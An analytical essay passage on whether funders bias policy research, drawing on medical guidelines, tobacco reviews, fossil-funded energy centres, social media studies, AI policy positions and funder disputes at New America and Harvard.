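Most AI policy work is closer to advice than to a clinical trial, so its nearest medical equivalents are treatment guidelines, reports by committees that advise drug regulators, and editorials. Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of such documents in *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (2020). The table shows how much more often documents recommended a drug or device when their authors had a financial conflict of interest.

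| Type of document | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 | 86 |
| Advisory committee reports | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 | 629 |
| Opinion pieces | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 | 284 |
| Narrative reviews | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 | 457 |
| All four combined | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 | 1,456 |

If half of the documents without conflicts recommended a treatment, a relative risk of 1.26 would mean that 63% of those with conflicts did. In all four types of document, those with conflicts recommended treatments more often, but the difference is statistically significant only when the four types are combined. Nejstgaard and colleagues had not planned that combined analysis.

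The figure for opinion pieces is the largest and the least certain. Its interval runs from slightly below 1 to more than 7, which gives little idea of how large the difference is. It would make sense for funding to matter more there, because an editorial writer can choose which evidence to mention and doesn't have to follow a protocol. Many policy briefs are written with the same freedom.

A bigger problem is that 15 of the 21 studies may have compared documents that weren't comparable. For example, one guideline might cover a good drug for one group of patients, and another a mediocre drug for a different group. Committee votes could avoid this problem, since all members consider the same drug and evidence. Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports* warns that members with financial conflicts may be more likely to vote in favour.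 But a company may have hired a member as a consultant because that person already liked its drug.

Nejstgaard and colleagues also looked for evidence on non-financial interests and found one study, of 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening. Guidelines with a radiologist among the authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening (relative risk 2.10, 95% confidence interval 0.92 to 4.77). Radiologists earn money from screening, but they may also believe in it because they have seen it find tumours. A sample of 12 can't settle much, but this is one of the few attempts to measure whether professional conviction has the same effect as a financial interest. The main worry about foundations that fund AI safety is that it does.

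### Passive smoking

The most extreme result of this kind comes from tobacco. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, collected 106 reviews of research on second-hand smoke. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%), a risk ratio of about 7.

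Barnes and Bero also checked whether a review's quality, topic, year or peer-review status could explain its conclusion, and none did. After accounting for all four, the odds ratio for industry ties was 88 (95% confidence interval 16 to 477). The interval is wide because few reviews went against the pattern, but even its lower end is far above any figure in the drug reviews.

Unpublished studies are unlikely to explain the gap here, because both groups of reviewers could read the same journals. They must have chosen different studies or judged them differently. But tobacco companies looked for scientists who would dispute the harm, as in Philip Morris's Project Whitecoat, so many of these reviewers may have been sceptical before they received any money. Recruiting sceptics could in principle produce a gap of 80 percentage points by itself. We therefore can't tell from the gap how many scientists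 changed their minds, though a legislator who read the industry-linked reviews would have been misled either way.

The tobacco companies also agreed on the factual question that mattered most to them. AI companies and foundations disagree about many things, including licensing and export controls, so there is less reason to expect nearly all the work they fund to reach the same conclusion.

### A million sentences about energy

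University energy centres resemble AI policy centres more closely than drug trials do. They publish reports for policymakers, mostly without peer review, and some depend heavily on companies with a stake in the subject. The MIT Energy Initiative has raised more than $1 billion since 2006, about 45% of it from oil and gas companies, according to Inside Climate News' *Fossil Fuel Funding Is ‘Embedded’ Across Academia*.

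In *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, Almond, Du and Papp (2022) studied reports from 26 university energy centres in the US, Britain and Canada, concentrating on natural gas. Gas causes less local pollution than coal when burned, and the industry has promoted it as a bridge to cleaner energy. But gas is mostly methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, and some of it leaks before it is burned.

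The researchers sorted the centres by how much they seemed to depend on fossil-fuel companies, using donor lists and other public information. Centres at MIT, Stanford and Columbia had received particularly large donations from the industry. The researchers then used a program called VADER to score 1,168,194 sentences that mentioned an energy source.

At fossil-funded centres, sentences about natural gas scored significantly more positive than sentences about renewable energy. Their scores for gas were as high as those of the American Gas Association, a trade group that promotes gas. At centres less reliant on fossil-fuel money, solar and hydropower scored higher than gas. Reports and tweets from fossil-funded centres were also more positive when they mentioned a company that funded the centre.

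### How the program scores a sentence

VADER has a list of several thousand words, each with a positive or negative score. It adds up the scores of the words in a sentence, with some adjustments for things like "not" and "very", and converts the total, s, to a number between −1 and 1:

score = s / √(s² + 15)

*Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al* (Bordoff and Heal, 2025) tests VADER on the sentence "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas." VADER's list gives "happy" 2.7 and "natural" 1.5, and the other words count for nothing. The word scores add up to 4.2, so the sentence scores 4.2 / √(4.2² + 15) = 0.735. VADER treats anything above 0.05 as positive, so it rates the sentence as strongly positive even though the sentence celebrates the end of natural gas. The program measures the mood of the sentence, which can be very different from the writer's opinion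 of gas.

VADER also scores "natural" as positive (1.5), so a sentence that mentions natural gas and has no other scored word gets a positive score of 1.5 / √(1.5² + 15) = 0.36. This is presumably why "Roughly half of buildings use natural gas for heating", one of the critics' examples from Columbia's reports, was scored as positive. A staff biography that mentions both natural gas and the Center on Global Energy Policy scored 0.56, which is the score "natural" and "energy" (1.1) produce together.

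Every centre gets this bonus when it writes about natural gas, so it should roughly cancel out when researchers compare gas sentences between centres. It doesn't cancel out when they compare gas with wind, solar or oil, because those words have no score. The study's headline finding, that fossil-funded centres favour gas over renewables, is therefore partly a product of the word list. Centres with less fossil funding had higher scores for solar and hydropower than for gas despite the bonus, so the scores understate how much they favour those sources.

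### The rebuttal from Columbia

Jason Bordoff is the founding director of Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy, one of the centres the study labelled fossil-funded. Geoffrey Heal is an economist at Columbia, where Almond also teaches. Bordoff has an obvious interest in the outcome, but anyone can check most of the rebuttal's arguments.

Bordoff and Heal examined the 1,556 extracts about natural gas that the study had taken from 87 of the centre's reports. About a third weren't sentences, because the software had collected table headings, page numbers, footnotes and lines that ran across two columns of text from the original PDFs. The extract with the highest score, 0.980, was a jumble of phrases about Israel, Islamic extremism and Chinese shipping from a two-column page. The second highest, at 0.974, was a list of references on Chinese gas imports.

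VADER scored almost 80% of these non-sentences as positive, so leaving them in made the centre look slightly more favourable to gas. If a third of the extracts were not sentences and 80% of those were positive, removing them would lower the positive share from 68% to about 62%.

The scoring method made a much bigger difference. Bordoff and Heal gave the same 1,556 extracts to ChatGPT and asked it for the sentiment towards natural gas in each.

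| Rating of Columbia's extracts | VADER | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 68% | 24% |
| Neutral | 16% | 65% |
| Negative | 16% | 11% |

ChatGPT also makes mistakes, but it was at least applied to the right question. Most of what the centre wrote about gas seems to have been neutral description. Among the other extracts, positive ones still outnumber negative ones by more than two to one.

This rescoring covered only Columbia's reports, so it doesn't show whether fossil-funded centres differ from others. Columbia's lead over another centre could persist or disappear if both were rescored. For example, if VADER rated 55% of the other centre's extracts as positive and ChatGPT rated 10%, Columbia's lead would be 13 points with VADER and 14 with ChatGPT. Someone would have to rescore all 26 centres to find out.

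Bordoff and Heal also object to the comparison group. Columbia's centre studies geopolitics, markets and economic development as well as climate change, while many of the centres with less fossil-fuel funding, such as Johns Hopkins's Initiative for Sustainable Energy Policy, concentrate on sustainability. Harvard's Belfer Center, which covers subjects closer to Columbia's, was not in the group. A second comparison group consisted of the UN's climate science panel, the Environmental Defense Fund and a trade association for renewable energy.

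This is a serious objection, although one of Bordoff and Heal's examples doesn't support it. They cite the centre's writing on Russia's gas cut-off after it invaded Ukraine, but the reports in the study end in December 2020. A better example is a 2018 report in the data on how American gas exports affect Russian policy. If an analyst writes that new gas supplies bring "stability" or "security" to Europe, VADER will give the text a high score, whoever pays the analyst's salary.

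The last objection is that Almond and colleagues emphasised the results that suited their argument. Bordoff and Heal report in their shorter paper, *Comments on Almond et al*, that centres with less fossil-fuel funding were more favourable towards oil than the fossil-funded centres, and that they also scored gas above wind. Most companies that fund energy centres earn far more from oil than from gas, so if their money bought favourable language, one might expect to see it for oil first.

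The oil result counts against the study's interpretation, though perhaps less than Bordoff and Heal suggest. Companies may care most about how climate experts describe gas, because gas is the product they present as part of the solution. But this explanation would be more convincing if the researchers had given it before they saw the results. The wind result is weaker evidence, because the bonus for "natural" could explain it.

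### What survives

Bordoff and Heal submitted the shorter paper to *Nature Climate Change*, the journal that had published the study. According to Bordoff and Heal's *Response to Nature Climate Change Study* (2025), a later version appeared in September 2025 on SSRN, a site for working papers. Almond and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply.

The claim that fossil-funded centres favour gas over renewables is probably unjustified, because it depends on comparing scores for different energy sources. It may well be true, more narrowly, that these centres write about gas in more positive language than other centres do. Garbled PDFs and a positive score for the word "natural" affect all the centres, and nobody has shown that they affect the fossil-funded ones more. But the difference in subject matter between the two groups of centres could explain the more positive language.

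The number of sentences also makes the study look more precise than it is. Sentences from one centre share authors, topics and a house style, so the study effectively has 26 observations for the question of funding, and three of them matter most. It is also uncertain which of the 26 centres had fossil-fuel funding. Papp told Gizmodo that many centres published little about their funding, and the three that stood out did so partly because they disclosed theirs. Some of the comparison centres may have had undisclosed fossil-fuel money, which would tend to hide a real difference.

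The finding about funders' names doesn't involve gas, so the rebuttal does not undermine it in the same way. VADER's designers built it for social media, so it should also work better on tweets than on reports. But centres often mention a company to thank it for a donation or welcome its speaker to an event. Positive words in those messages are a courtesy, and we can learn little from them about the centre's research.

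Only 23% of the reports that energy centres at MIT, Columbia and Stanford published between 2009 and 2020 stated who had funded them, a finding that doesn't depend on scoring. Columbia's centre says that gifts to it are for general use and that it clearly marks the rare projects with a specific sponsor. An MIT spokesperson told Gizmodo that funders had "no approval or rejection, no oversight" over its reports. If both statements are accurate, companies didn't edit the reports or commission most of them, but they could still have decided which centres grew.

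Subject matter may therefore be an alternative to the funding explanation or part of it. Oil companies may have given money to Columbia because it already studied energy markets and geopolitics, which would be selection. Columbia may also have used the money to hire more people to study gas, which would be influence even if none of them wrote anything biased. Comparing Columbia's centre with the Belfer Center would be a fairer way to detect slanted writing, but it would miss any effect of the funding on what Columbia's centre chose to study.

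### Fossil-fuel money in universities

Few researchers have looked for such effects. Hiltner, Eaton and colleagues (2024), in *Fossil fuel industry influence in higher education*, found only 35 publications from two decades on the industry's ties to universities in the US, Britain, Canada and Australia. Fourteen were academic, and 21 were reports by campaign groups and other organisations. According to Inside Climate News, the researchers went through about 14,000 journal articles on conflicts of interest, bias and research funding in all industries, and seven of them discussed fossil fuels.

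One of the academic papers sorted 82 publications by industry-sponsored energy centres at Rice University and Oxford by topic. Of these, 74 were about financial markets, geopolitics or security, and five were about renewable energy. There was no comparison group, though, and a centre in Houston might study oil markets whoever funded it.

Internal documents show more about what companies wanted. A 1998 strategy memo from the American Petroleum Institute, an industry association, recommended building relationships with scientists "whose research in this field supports our position", that is, choosing scientists who already agreed with it. A 1978 manual for industries facing regulation went further, advising companies to give leading experts grants or consulting work discreetly, so that the experts would not notice they had lost their objectivity. In 2017 a public relations firm suggested to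 BP that Princeton could help in "authenticating BP's commitment to low carbon", a benefit BP could gain from the university's name alone.

The documents are stronger evidence of intentions than of results. Louisiana State University is a clearer case of control. It let Shell and Exxon, which had both made large donations, review academic studies and influence research activities, according to a Guardian investigation cited in DeSmog's *How Oil And Gas Companies Infiltrate Higher Education to Maintain Influence*. A centre that follows the rules MIT describes could not allow either, so cases like this are weak evidence of how common the practice is.

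Geoffrey Supran, one of the review's authors, has experienced the softer kind of influence himself. An oil company paid for the first year of his doctorate at MIT, took students to Italian banquets and gave them stationery with its logo. Supran told Inside Climate News that his only association with the company had been positive until he began to follow the industry's politics. He is now one of the industry's best-known academic critics. The company's generosity created goodwill that didn't last in his case, but people whose goodwill did last are less likely to tell reporters about it.

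Hiltner and colleagues describe universities as a vehicle of "climate obstruction", and their funders include the High Tide Foundation, a philanthropy that supports action on climate change. By the standard they apply to oil companies, their views and funding are relevant to judging their work.

### Getting from a gap to a cause

Most of these comparisons can't separate the influence of funding from the funders' selection of what to fund, because drug companies chose which drugs to test and what to compare them with, tobacco companies chose which scientists to fund, and oil companies chose which research centres to fund.

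Oostrom got closer to the cause by comparing studies of the same question. Researchers could do the same in AI policy by collecting every report on one proposal, such as licences for companies that build advanced AI, from institutes with different funders. Readers who didn't know the funder could then record what each report recommended. Unlike VADER, this method wouldn't count cheerful wording as a favourable opinion, and it would treat company and foundation grantees the same way.

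It would still not rule out selection among institutes, because a free-market think tank that received a company's grant might have opposed licensing without it. To account for this, the researchers would also need each institute's reports from before the grant, and some institutes would have none on the subject.

Finding enough reports would also be difficult. If half of the unfunded reports supported licensing and the true relative risk were 1.26, as in the review of medical advice, a study would need about 230 independent reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few AI proposals have attracted that many. A first study would probably have to combine several proposals, and would then have to make sure that funded and unfunded institutes had written about the same ones.

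## Studies of funding and views in technology and AI research

Researchers have counted companies' ties to technology research, and one study compared the research topics of authors with and without such ties. Surveys show where AI researchers at companies disagree with those at universities. But these studies provide little evidence about whether funding changes anyone's views on policy.

### Company authors in language research

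Bosten and Kleinberg examined 58,687 papers on language technology, the field behind chatbots, from 2000 to 2024. About 28% had at least one author who listed a company affiliation. That share stayed below 25% from 2002 to 2018 and peaked at 36% in 2022. Company authors were most common at prestigious conferences. At EMNLP, a leading conference, 35% of papers had one, compared with 18% at workshops. Fewer than 3% of all papers had only company authors, so most papers with a company author were collaborations.

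Bosten and Kleinberg measured ties to industry, but not research topics, conclusions or policy views. Their measure is also narrow. A professor whose laboratory is funded by a Google grant counts as purely academic, while a Google engineer who helped build a translation system counts as having a conflict of interest, even though readers could see the engineer's employer on the paper's first page.

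Comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company would remove the effect of permanent differences between people, as the study of federal judges did. But some researchers join a company because their interests have already changed. Companies may also control what their staff publish, so a change in someone's papers wouldn't necessarily mean their views had changed.

### Social media research

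Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, looked for less visible ties. They collected 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and searched public records for the authors' links to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft. They counted jobs, grants and joint papers with a company's staff, but only those within the journal's required disclosure period of three to five years.

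| Kind of tie | Share of the 295 papers |
|---|---|
| An author worked for a company | 8% |
| The authors declared a competing interest | 13% |
| Some tie was visible in the paper | 20% |
| Some tie appeared in the paper or public records | 49% |

In 227 of the papers, the authors explicitly declared that they had no competing interests. The researchers found a tie in 42% of these.

Half of the papers had a tie, but only 21% of the 1,210 authors did, because one author with a tie is enough to give a paper one. If every paper had three authors picked at random, about 51% of papers would have a tie (1 − 0.79³). But the ties were concentrated among prominent people. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the total years of company funding and collaboration, and authors with six or more of these papers almost always had a tie.

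The true figures could be higher. When the researchers checked the CVs of academics who had edited these papers, they found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded those academics. Some of the missing ties would belong to people already counted as having ties, so not all of them would add to the total.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also estimate that about 80% of the papers had a tied author, editor or reviewer. This estimate is less certain than the 49% because it relies on 82 reviewers who had allowed journals to name them, and they may differ from reviewers who stay anonymous.

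The study's most useful result for AI policy is that industry ties varied by topic. The researchers sorted the papers into five groups by the sources they cited in common. In three groups (mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis), the share of papers with ties was about what the researchers would expect if companies had no preference. Ties were more common than that in research on why people share misinformation, and less common in research on how the platforms work. Studying the platforms seems more likely to reveal harms that a company would have to fix by changing its product.

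Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether the companies drew researchers towards studying misinformation or supported people who already did. Each group also contains only 31 to 82 papers, so the topic pattern is a good reason to look at other fields but doesn't prove a general rule.

Papers with industry ties received about twice as much attention as the others, including more citations in policy documents. This attention could help a company even if every paper was sound. Companies may also work with researchers who were already well known, or give them data that makes their papers more interesting, and either could explain some of the difference. The study covers ties, topics and attention, but doesn't compare the conclusions of papers on the same topic or measure anyone's policy views.

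### Different standards for good and bad news

In a 2025 perspective on industry influence, Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue mainly from cases, but they include one rough count. Meta's research blog lists more than 1,000 people who received its grants or fellowships, but a search found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta funding. This suggests that some recipients don't disclose their funding, but it can't show how many, because one recipient might publish ten papers and another none.

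The perspective also compares how Meta's researchers and their collaborators judged evidence of benefits and harms. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that a result at least that large would occur by chance alone less than 5% of the time. One internal Meta study of well-being used a looser limit of 0.1 when looking for benefits.

Meta's study of the 2020 US election, conducted with academics, used a stricter threshold for significance than the well-being study. It found that people who left the platform cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump. The p-value was 0.015, but it rose to 0.076 after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested, so they reported no significant effect. The adjusted result would have been significant under the well-being study's threshold.

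The adjustment was reasonable, since a study that tests many outcomes will usually find a few apparent effects by chance. It would be a problem if the company's studies habitually made the adjustment only when the results might embarrass the company. The perspective cites a handful of papers in which this seems to have happened, too few to establish a habit. Someone could test for one by collecting all of Meta's published experiments and recording whether each made the adjustment. Unlike the counts of ties, that would measure how funding affects conclusions.

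### An AI policy paper with unlisted affiliations

In the prominent 2024 paper *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that would be hard to reverse. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, found that five of the 17 had company affiliations that the paper did not list. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the other four had co-founded companies, including World Labs, Databricks and Together.ai.

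In October 2024 the paper's authors added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that the piece reflected only their personal views. The note did not name the companies, so a congressional aide who read it could not tell whether the conflicts of interest involved a company that the aide's bill would regulate.

Casper and colleagues are right that the affiliations should have been in the paper. Their finding is about disclosure and doesn't show that the affiliations influenced the argument. The other 12 authors signed the same text. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers known for criticising the industry's claims, have also warned against basing policy on speculative estimates of AI risk. The paper called for a registry, testing and incident reporting, so it was not simply a case against regulation.

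Casper and colleagues also compare recent statements about AI with past statements by opponents of tobacco and climate regulation. The similarities are striking, but people can ask for more evidence either to delay regulation or because the evidence is weak. Casper and colleagues favour rules that would make companies produce more evidence, so they also had a position to defend.

### Surveys of researchers at companies and universities

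The clearest measurements of opinion come from two surveys in 2024. Pew Research Center (2025) received answers from 1,013 American AI experts, 12% of those it tried to survey. It found the experts through lists of speakers and authors at 21 conferences. About 669 worked at universities and about 213 at companies.

In *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) found that 60% of university experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of company experts. This was the largest gap they reported between the two groups. The table shows three other gaps from Pew's results, with margins of error calculated from the approximate group sizes.

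| Opinion | University | Company | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in companies | 60% | 39% | 21 (± 8) |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 45% | 54% | 9 (± 8) |
| AI will be good for the US over 20 years | 55% | 63% | 8 (± 8) |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 75% | 80% | 5 (± 6) |

Only the gap in confidence is clearly larger than chance would explain. The margins of error are valid only if the experts who replied were typical of those who didn't, which nobody can check.

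McClain and colleagues report that the two groups had similar views of the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. Experts overall worried more that the government would regulate too little than too much. Pew's published tables don't break down that answer by employer, so they can't show whether company researchers were more in favor of light regulation.

The other survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), came closer to addressing a specific policy. The paper analysed answers from 4,260 researchers around the world, about 3,280 at universities or research organisations and about 980 in industry or government. The response rate was 7.6%.

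One survey asked academic and industry researchers whether AI companies should need explicit permission from the creators of text or images before training models on them. Such a rule could cost AI companies a great deal of money, but 43% of industry researchers supported it, compared with 47% of academics, and the difference was not statistically significant. The survey was large enough that a gap of 15 or 20 points would have been obvious.

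The two groups differed more on other questions. Company researchers were more likely than university researchers to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. Asked for their greatest worry, 7% of company researchers named hype, compared with 4% of university researchers. Almost none named environmental damage, compared with 2% at universities. O'Donovan and colleagues found no significant difference in how the groups viewed AI's effects on different parts of society.

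Together, the surveys suggest that people who work for companies trust companies more, but are not necessarily more opposed to regulating them. Selection could account for much of the gap in trust, since a researcher who thinks AI companies are reckless is less likely to apply to one and more likely to leave. Company experts may also know more about what their employers do to make AI safe, or may dislike thinking badly of them.

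Neither survey compares academics who have company grants with those who don't. The Grey Hoodie Project showed that many university researchers have such grants, so the university groups include people with company funding. Students also made up 40% of the Pew sample, and some of the university respondents probably hoped to work for a company.

### Funders and grantees on California's SB 1047

Researchers can also look for influence in public positions on particular bills. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. In the veto message, which Casper and colleagues quote, Newsom said that policy must rest on empirical evidence.

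The companies disagreed about the bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author that such rules should come from the federal government. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and then told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", although it said it wasn't certain.

Open Philanthropy, a safety-minded foundation, had funded organizations on both sides of the bill. It had given millions of dollars to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose political arm was among the bill's sponsors, as was Encode. It had also funded OpenAI, which opposed the bill. The two organizations differed because the Center for AI Safety exists to reduce catastrophic risk, while OpenAI had become a large business by 2024 and no longer needed the foundation's money.

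Some people disagreed with the companies that paid them. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, signed a letter urging Newsom to approve the bill. A salary creates much more dependence than a research grant, so the letter is good evidence that company money doesn't always determine what people say in public. The letter doesn't show how common such independence is, because employees who disagreed but kept quiet left no record.

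### Funders and grantees on federal pre-emption

Federal pre-emption means that a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year freeze on most state regulation of AI, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The table lists some of the main positions on the freeze and on SB 1047.

| Organisation | Relevant funding | SB 1047 | Federal pre-emption in 2025 |
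|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Funds think tanks | Opposed | Asked for it, for the most advanced models |
| R Street Institute | Google grantee | Researchers opposed it | Researchers supported a freeze |
| Brookings Institution | Google grantee | No institutional position | Some researchers warned against the freeze |
| OpenAI | Funds think tanks | Opposed | Asked for it |
| Anthropic | Funds research | Cautiously favourable | Opposed the freeze |
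| Encode | Foundations, no company money | Co-sponsored | Opposed the freeze |

Google's two grantees show why a match between a grantee's views and its funder's proves little about whether the money changed those views. R Street favours free markets, and its best-known writer on the subject, Adam Thierer, published a book against restrictive technology regulation in 2014, nine years before Google set up its fund for think tanks. Thierer would very probably have supported the freeze without Google's money. Brookings researchers also received money from the fund, but they criticised a policy close to what Google wanted.

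Detecting influence would require comparing R Street with free-market think tanks that have no technology funding. If nearly all of them supported the freeze, R Street's support would be almost no evidence of Google's influence. Stronger evidence would be a think tank that changed its position after receiving a grant, or that argued for free markets on every subject except the one where its funder wanted protection. The comparison would also need to include think tanks that took no public position, because a grantee that disagrees with its funder might avoid the subject.

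The same problems affect philanthropy. Encode refuses company money, but that doesn't make its agreement with safety-minded donors independent, since those donors chose to support it knowing what it campaigned for. The agreement also doesn't show that the donors changed Encode's views.

By 2026 positions on federal pre-emption of state AI laws had become harder to classify as for or against. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had objected to freezing state laws without a federal standard to replace them, but accepted that a national transparency rule could override them. Newer proposals combined pre-emption with federal rules. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a House draft that would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. It would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at the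 development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft federal bill would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Labour unions and consumer advocates objected to the draft. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). These groups opposed the draft for different reasons, and their funders could have other reasons still.

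A Senate draft in September went further. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, while still overriding state laws. A foundation worried about catastrophe might welcome the first two provisions and dislike the third. If its grantee then supported the whole bill, an outsider couldn't tell whether the foundation and grantee agreed, so researchers would have to record their positions on each provision separately.

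### Following accepted and rejected applicants

The most useful study not yet done would survey a fellowship's finalists before the programme announced its decisions, then survey both the fellows and the narrowly rejected applicants one, three and five years later.

Ideally, the programme would fill its last places by lottery among applicants it considered equally good. Judges had to wait their turn for Manne's course, which had a similar effect by accident. Without a lottery, researchers could compare applicants who scored just above and just below the cut-off, although there would be fewer people to compare.

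The main difficulty is the number of people. Suppose about half of the applicants support some policy and the researchers want to detect a 10-point difference between the groups. The usual formula for the number needed in each group is

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here p is the average level of support (0.5) and d is the difference (0.10). The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The study therefore needs 2 × 0.25 × 7.84 / 0.01 = 392 people in each group. The table shows the differences a study could detect with groups of other sizes.

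| People in each group | Smallest difference the study could reliably detect |
|---|---|
| 35 (Horizon's 2026 cohort) | 33 points |
| 81 (GovAI's seasonal fellows in 2025) | 22 points |
| 392 | 10 points |
| 1,568 | 5 points |

At its 2025 size, GovAI would need almost five years to produce 392 fellows, and Horizon would need about 11 years. An effect of 22 points would be larger than almost any estimate for training in medicine or law, so a study of one cohort would probably not detect an effect even if the fellowship did change people's views.

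The study would need fewer fellows if it included four rejected applicants, who are much easier to find, for each fellow. It would then need 245 fellows and 980 rejected applicants. The survey before the decisions would help even more, because people's earlier answers predict much of what they say later. If the correlation between earlier and later answers were 0.7, the study would need about half as many people, roughly 125 fellows and 500 rejected applicants. GovAI could supply that many fellows in two years, if enough of the rejected applicants had come close to winning a place.

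The required sample size would rise again because some rejected applicants would get into a similar programme elsewhere. If 90% of accepted applicants took up their place and 40% of rejected applicants found an equivalent one, the share who had done a fellowship would differ by only 50 percentage points between the groups. A real effect of 10 points would then look like 5, and the study would need four times as many people to detect it.

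A fair test would also include both company-funded and philanthropic programmes. Comparing their effects is harder than measuring either one, because each effect is itself a difference between two groups. Without the earlier survey answers, researchers would need about 784 people in each of four groups to detect a 10-point gap between the effects. Programmes would have to combine several years of applicants, and probably share them with one research team.

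That team should be independent of the programmes and not share individual answers with them. Applicants who thought selectors might see their answers would have a reason to say what the selectors wanted to hear. The questions should cover specific policies, such as licensing and pre-emption, as well as which risks people consider most important. Researchers could also record what applicants later publish, since some people might keep their opinions but stop writing about the ones a future funder would dislike.

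## Disputes in which a technology funder was accused of interfering

Much of the argument about technology companies' influence on policy research draws on a few public disputes. The two best known, at the think tank New America and at Harvard, are documented in emails and recordings. Critics of funded congressional fellows mostly lacked such records. The emails and recordings show how a donor's displeasure can reach a researcher, but they don't establish whether anyone lost their job because of it.

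### New America and Open Markets

Google and the family foundation of Eric Schmidt, its former chief executive, gave New America a total of $21 million, according to The Intercept (2017). New America housed Open Markets, a team led by Barry Lynn that campaigned against monopolies, including Google.

In June 2016 Open Markets was about to hold a conference on monopolies, with Senator Elizabeth Warren as the main speaker. Anne-Marie Slaughter, New America's chief executive, was due to meet Google's top lobbyist and asked Lynn why Google had received no warning. She wrote that Lynn was "imperilling" other people's funding while New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google. Lynn replied that his team didn't normally alert companies to its events, and that he had discouraged Warren from giving the speech at New America's own annual conference, where it might have caused discomfort.

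A year later the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and Lynn published a 150-word statement praising the decision. The New York Times reported that Schmidt complained to Slaughter. The statement disappeared from New America's website for a time, and on 29 June 2017 Slaughter told Lynn that Open Markets would have to leave.

Lynn replied that he understood Google's reaction to be the reason. Slaughter answered that she was "absolutely not" acting on any response from Google, and that his behaviour had troubled colleagues for more than a year. Sarah Miller, who left with Lynn, gave Axios a third-hand account of a message from Schmidt, based on what Slaughter had told Lynn (*Researcher parts ways with Google-funded think tank*, 2017).

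Lynn went to the Times in August and accused Google of "throwing its money around Washington and Brussels, and then pulling the strings" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2017). In a public statement, New America (2017) called the suggestion that Google had lobbied for the team's removal "absolutely false", and Slaughter pointed out that Google had known Open Markets' position for more than ten years. Farrell reports in *A liberal think tank has just pushed out an employee* that Schmidt also denied any link.

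The two explanations overlap more than either side admitted. Slaughter complained that Lynn failed to give colleagues notice of things that affected their programmes, and one reason they wanted notice was to prepare donors. *Has the New America Foundation Lost its Way?* (Cohen, 2018) quotes a recording of the staff meeting that followed, in which Slaughter said courtesy required giving funders "a heads-up" about really bad news. Lynn could therefore have lost his position for breaking a norm that existed largely because of donors, even if no donor asked for his removal.

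New America also had reason to worry about money. It was forecasting an $11 million fall in net assets for 2017, and companies' share of its revenue had risen from 5% in 2014 to 12% in 2016. In an earlier episode, the head of a battery company called Slaughter to discuss funding New America and raised concerns about a fellow's reporting on the company. Slaughter passed the objections on to the fellow's editor and later apologised to the fellow. This is a clearer example of how funding pressure is passed on, because nobody disputes that the call and the conversation with the editor happened.

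New America's board hired a consultant, who interviewed nearly 40 people connected with the think tank. Most of the employees interviewed felt confident that it was independent, and the consultant found that people did not attribute Lynn's departure to funder pressure. They knew Lynn and how he worked, so their opinion is some evidence. But his team had already left, and the employees who remained had a reason to think well of their employer.

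The team became the independent Open Markets Institute. New America began publishing how much each donor gives and for what purpose, but decided against an official policy on whether staff should warn funders about unwelcome work.

### Joan Donovan and Harvard

Joan Donovan, who studies online misinformation, ran a research project at Harvard's Kennedy School from December 2018. She was a staff member rather than a professor. She refused money and data from technology companies and raised $12 million elsewhere, according to *Disclosure of Evidence of Meta (formerly Facebook) influencing Harvard University’s Kennedy School* (2023), a complaint that the legal nonprofit Whistleblower Aid filed for her.

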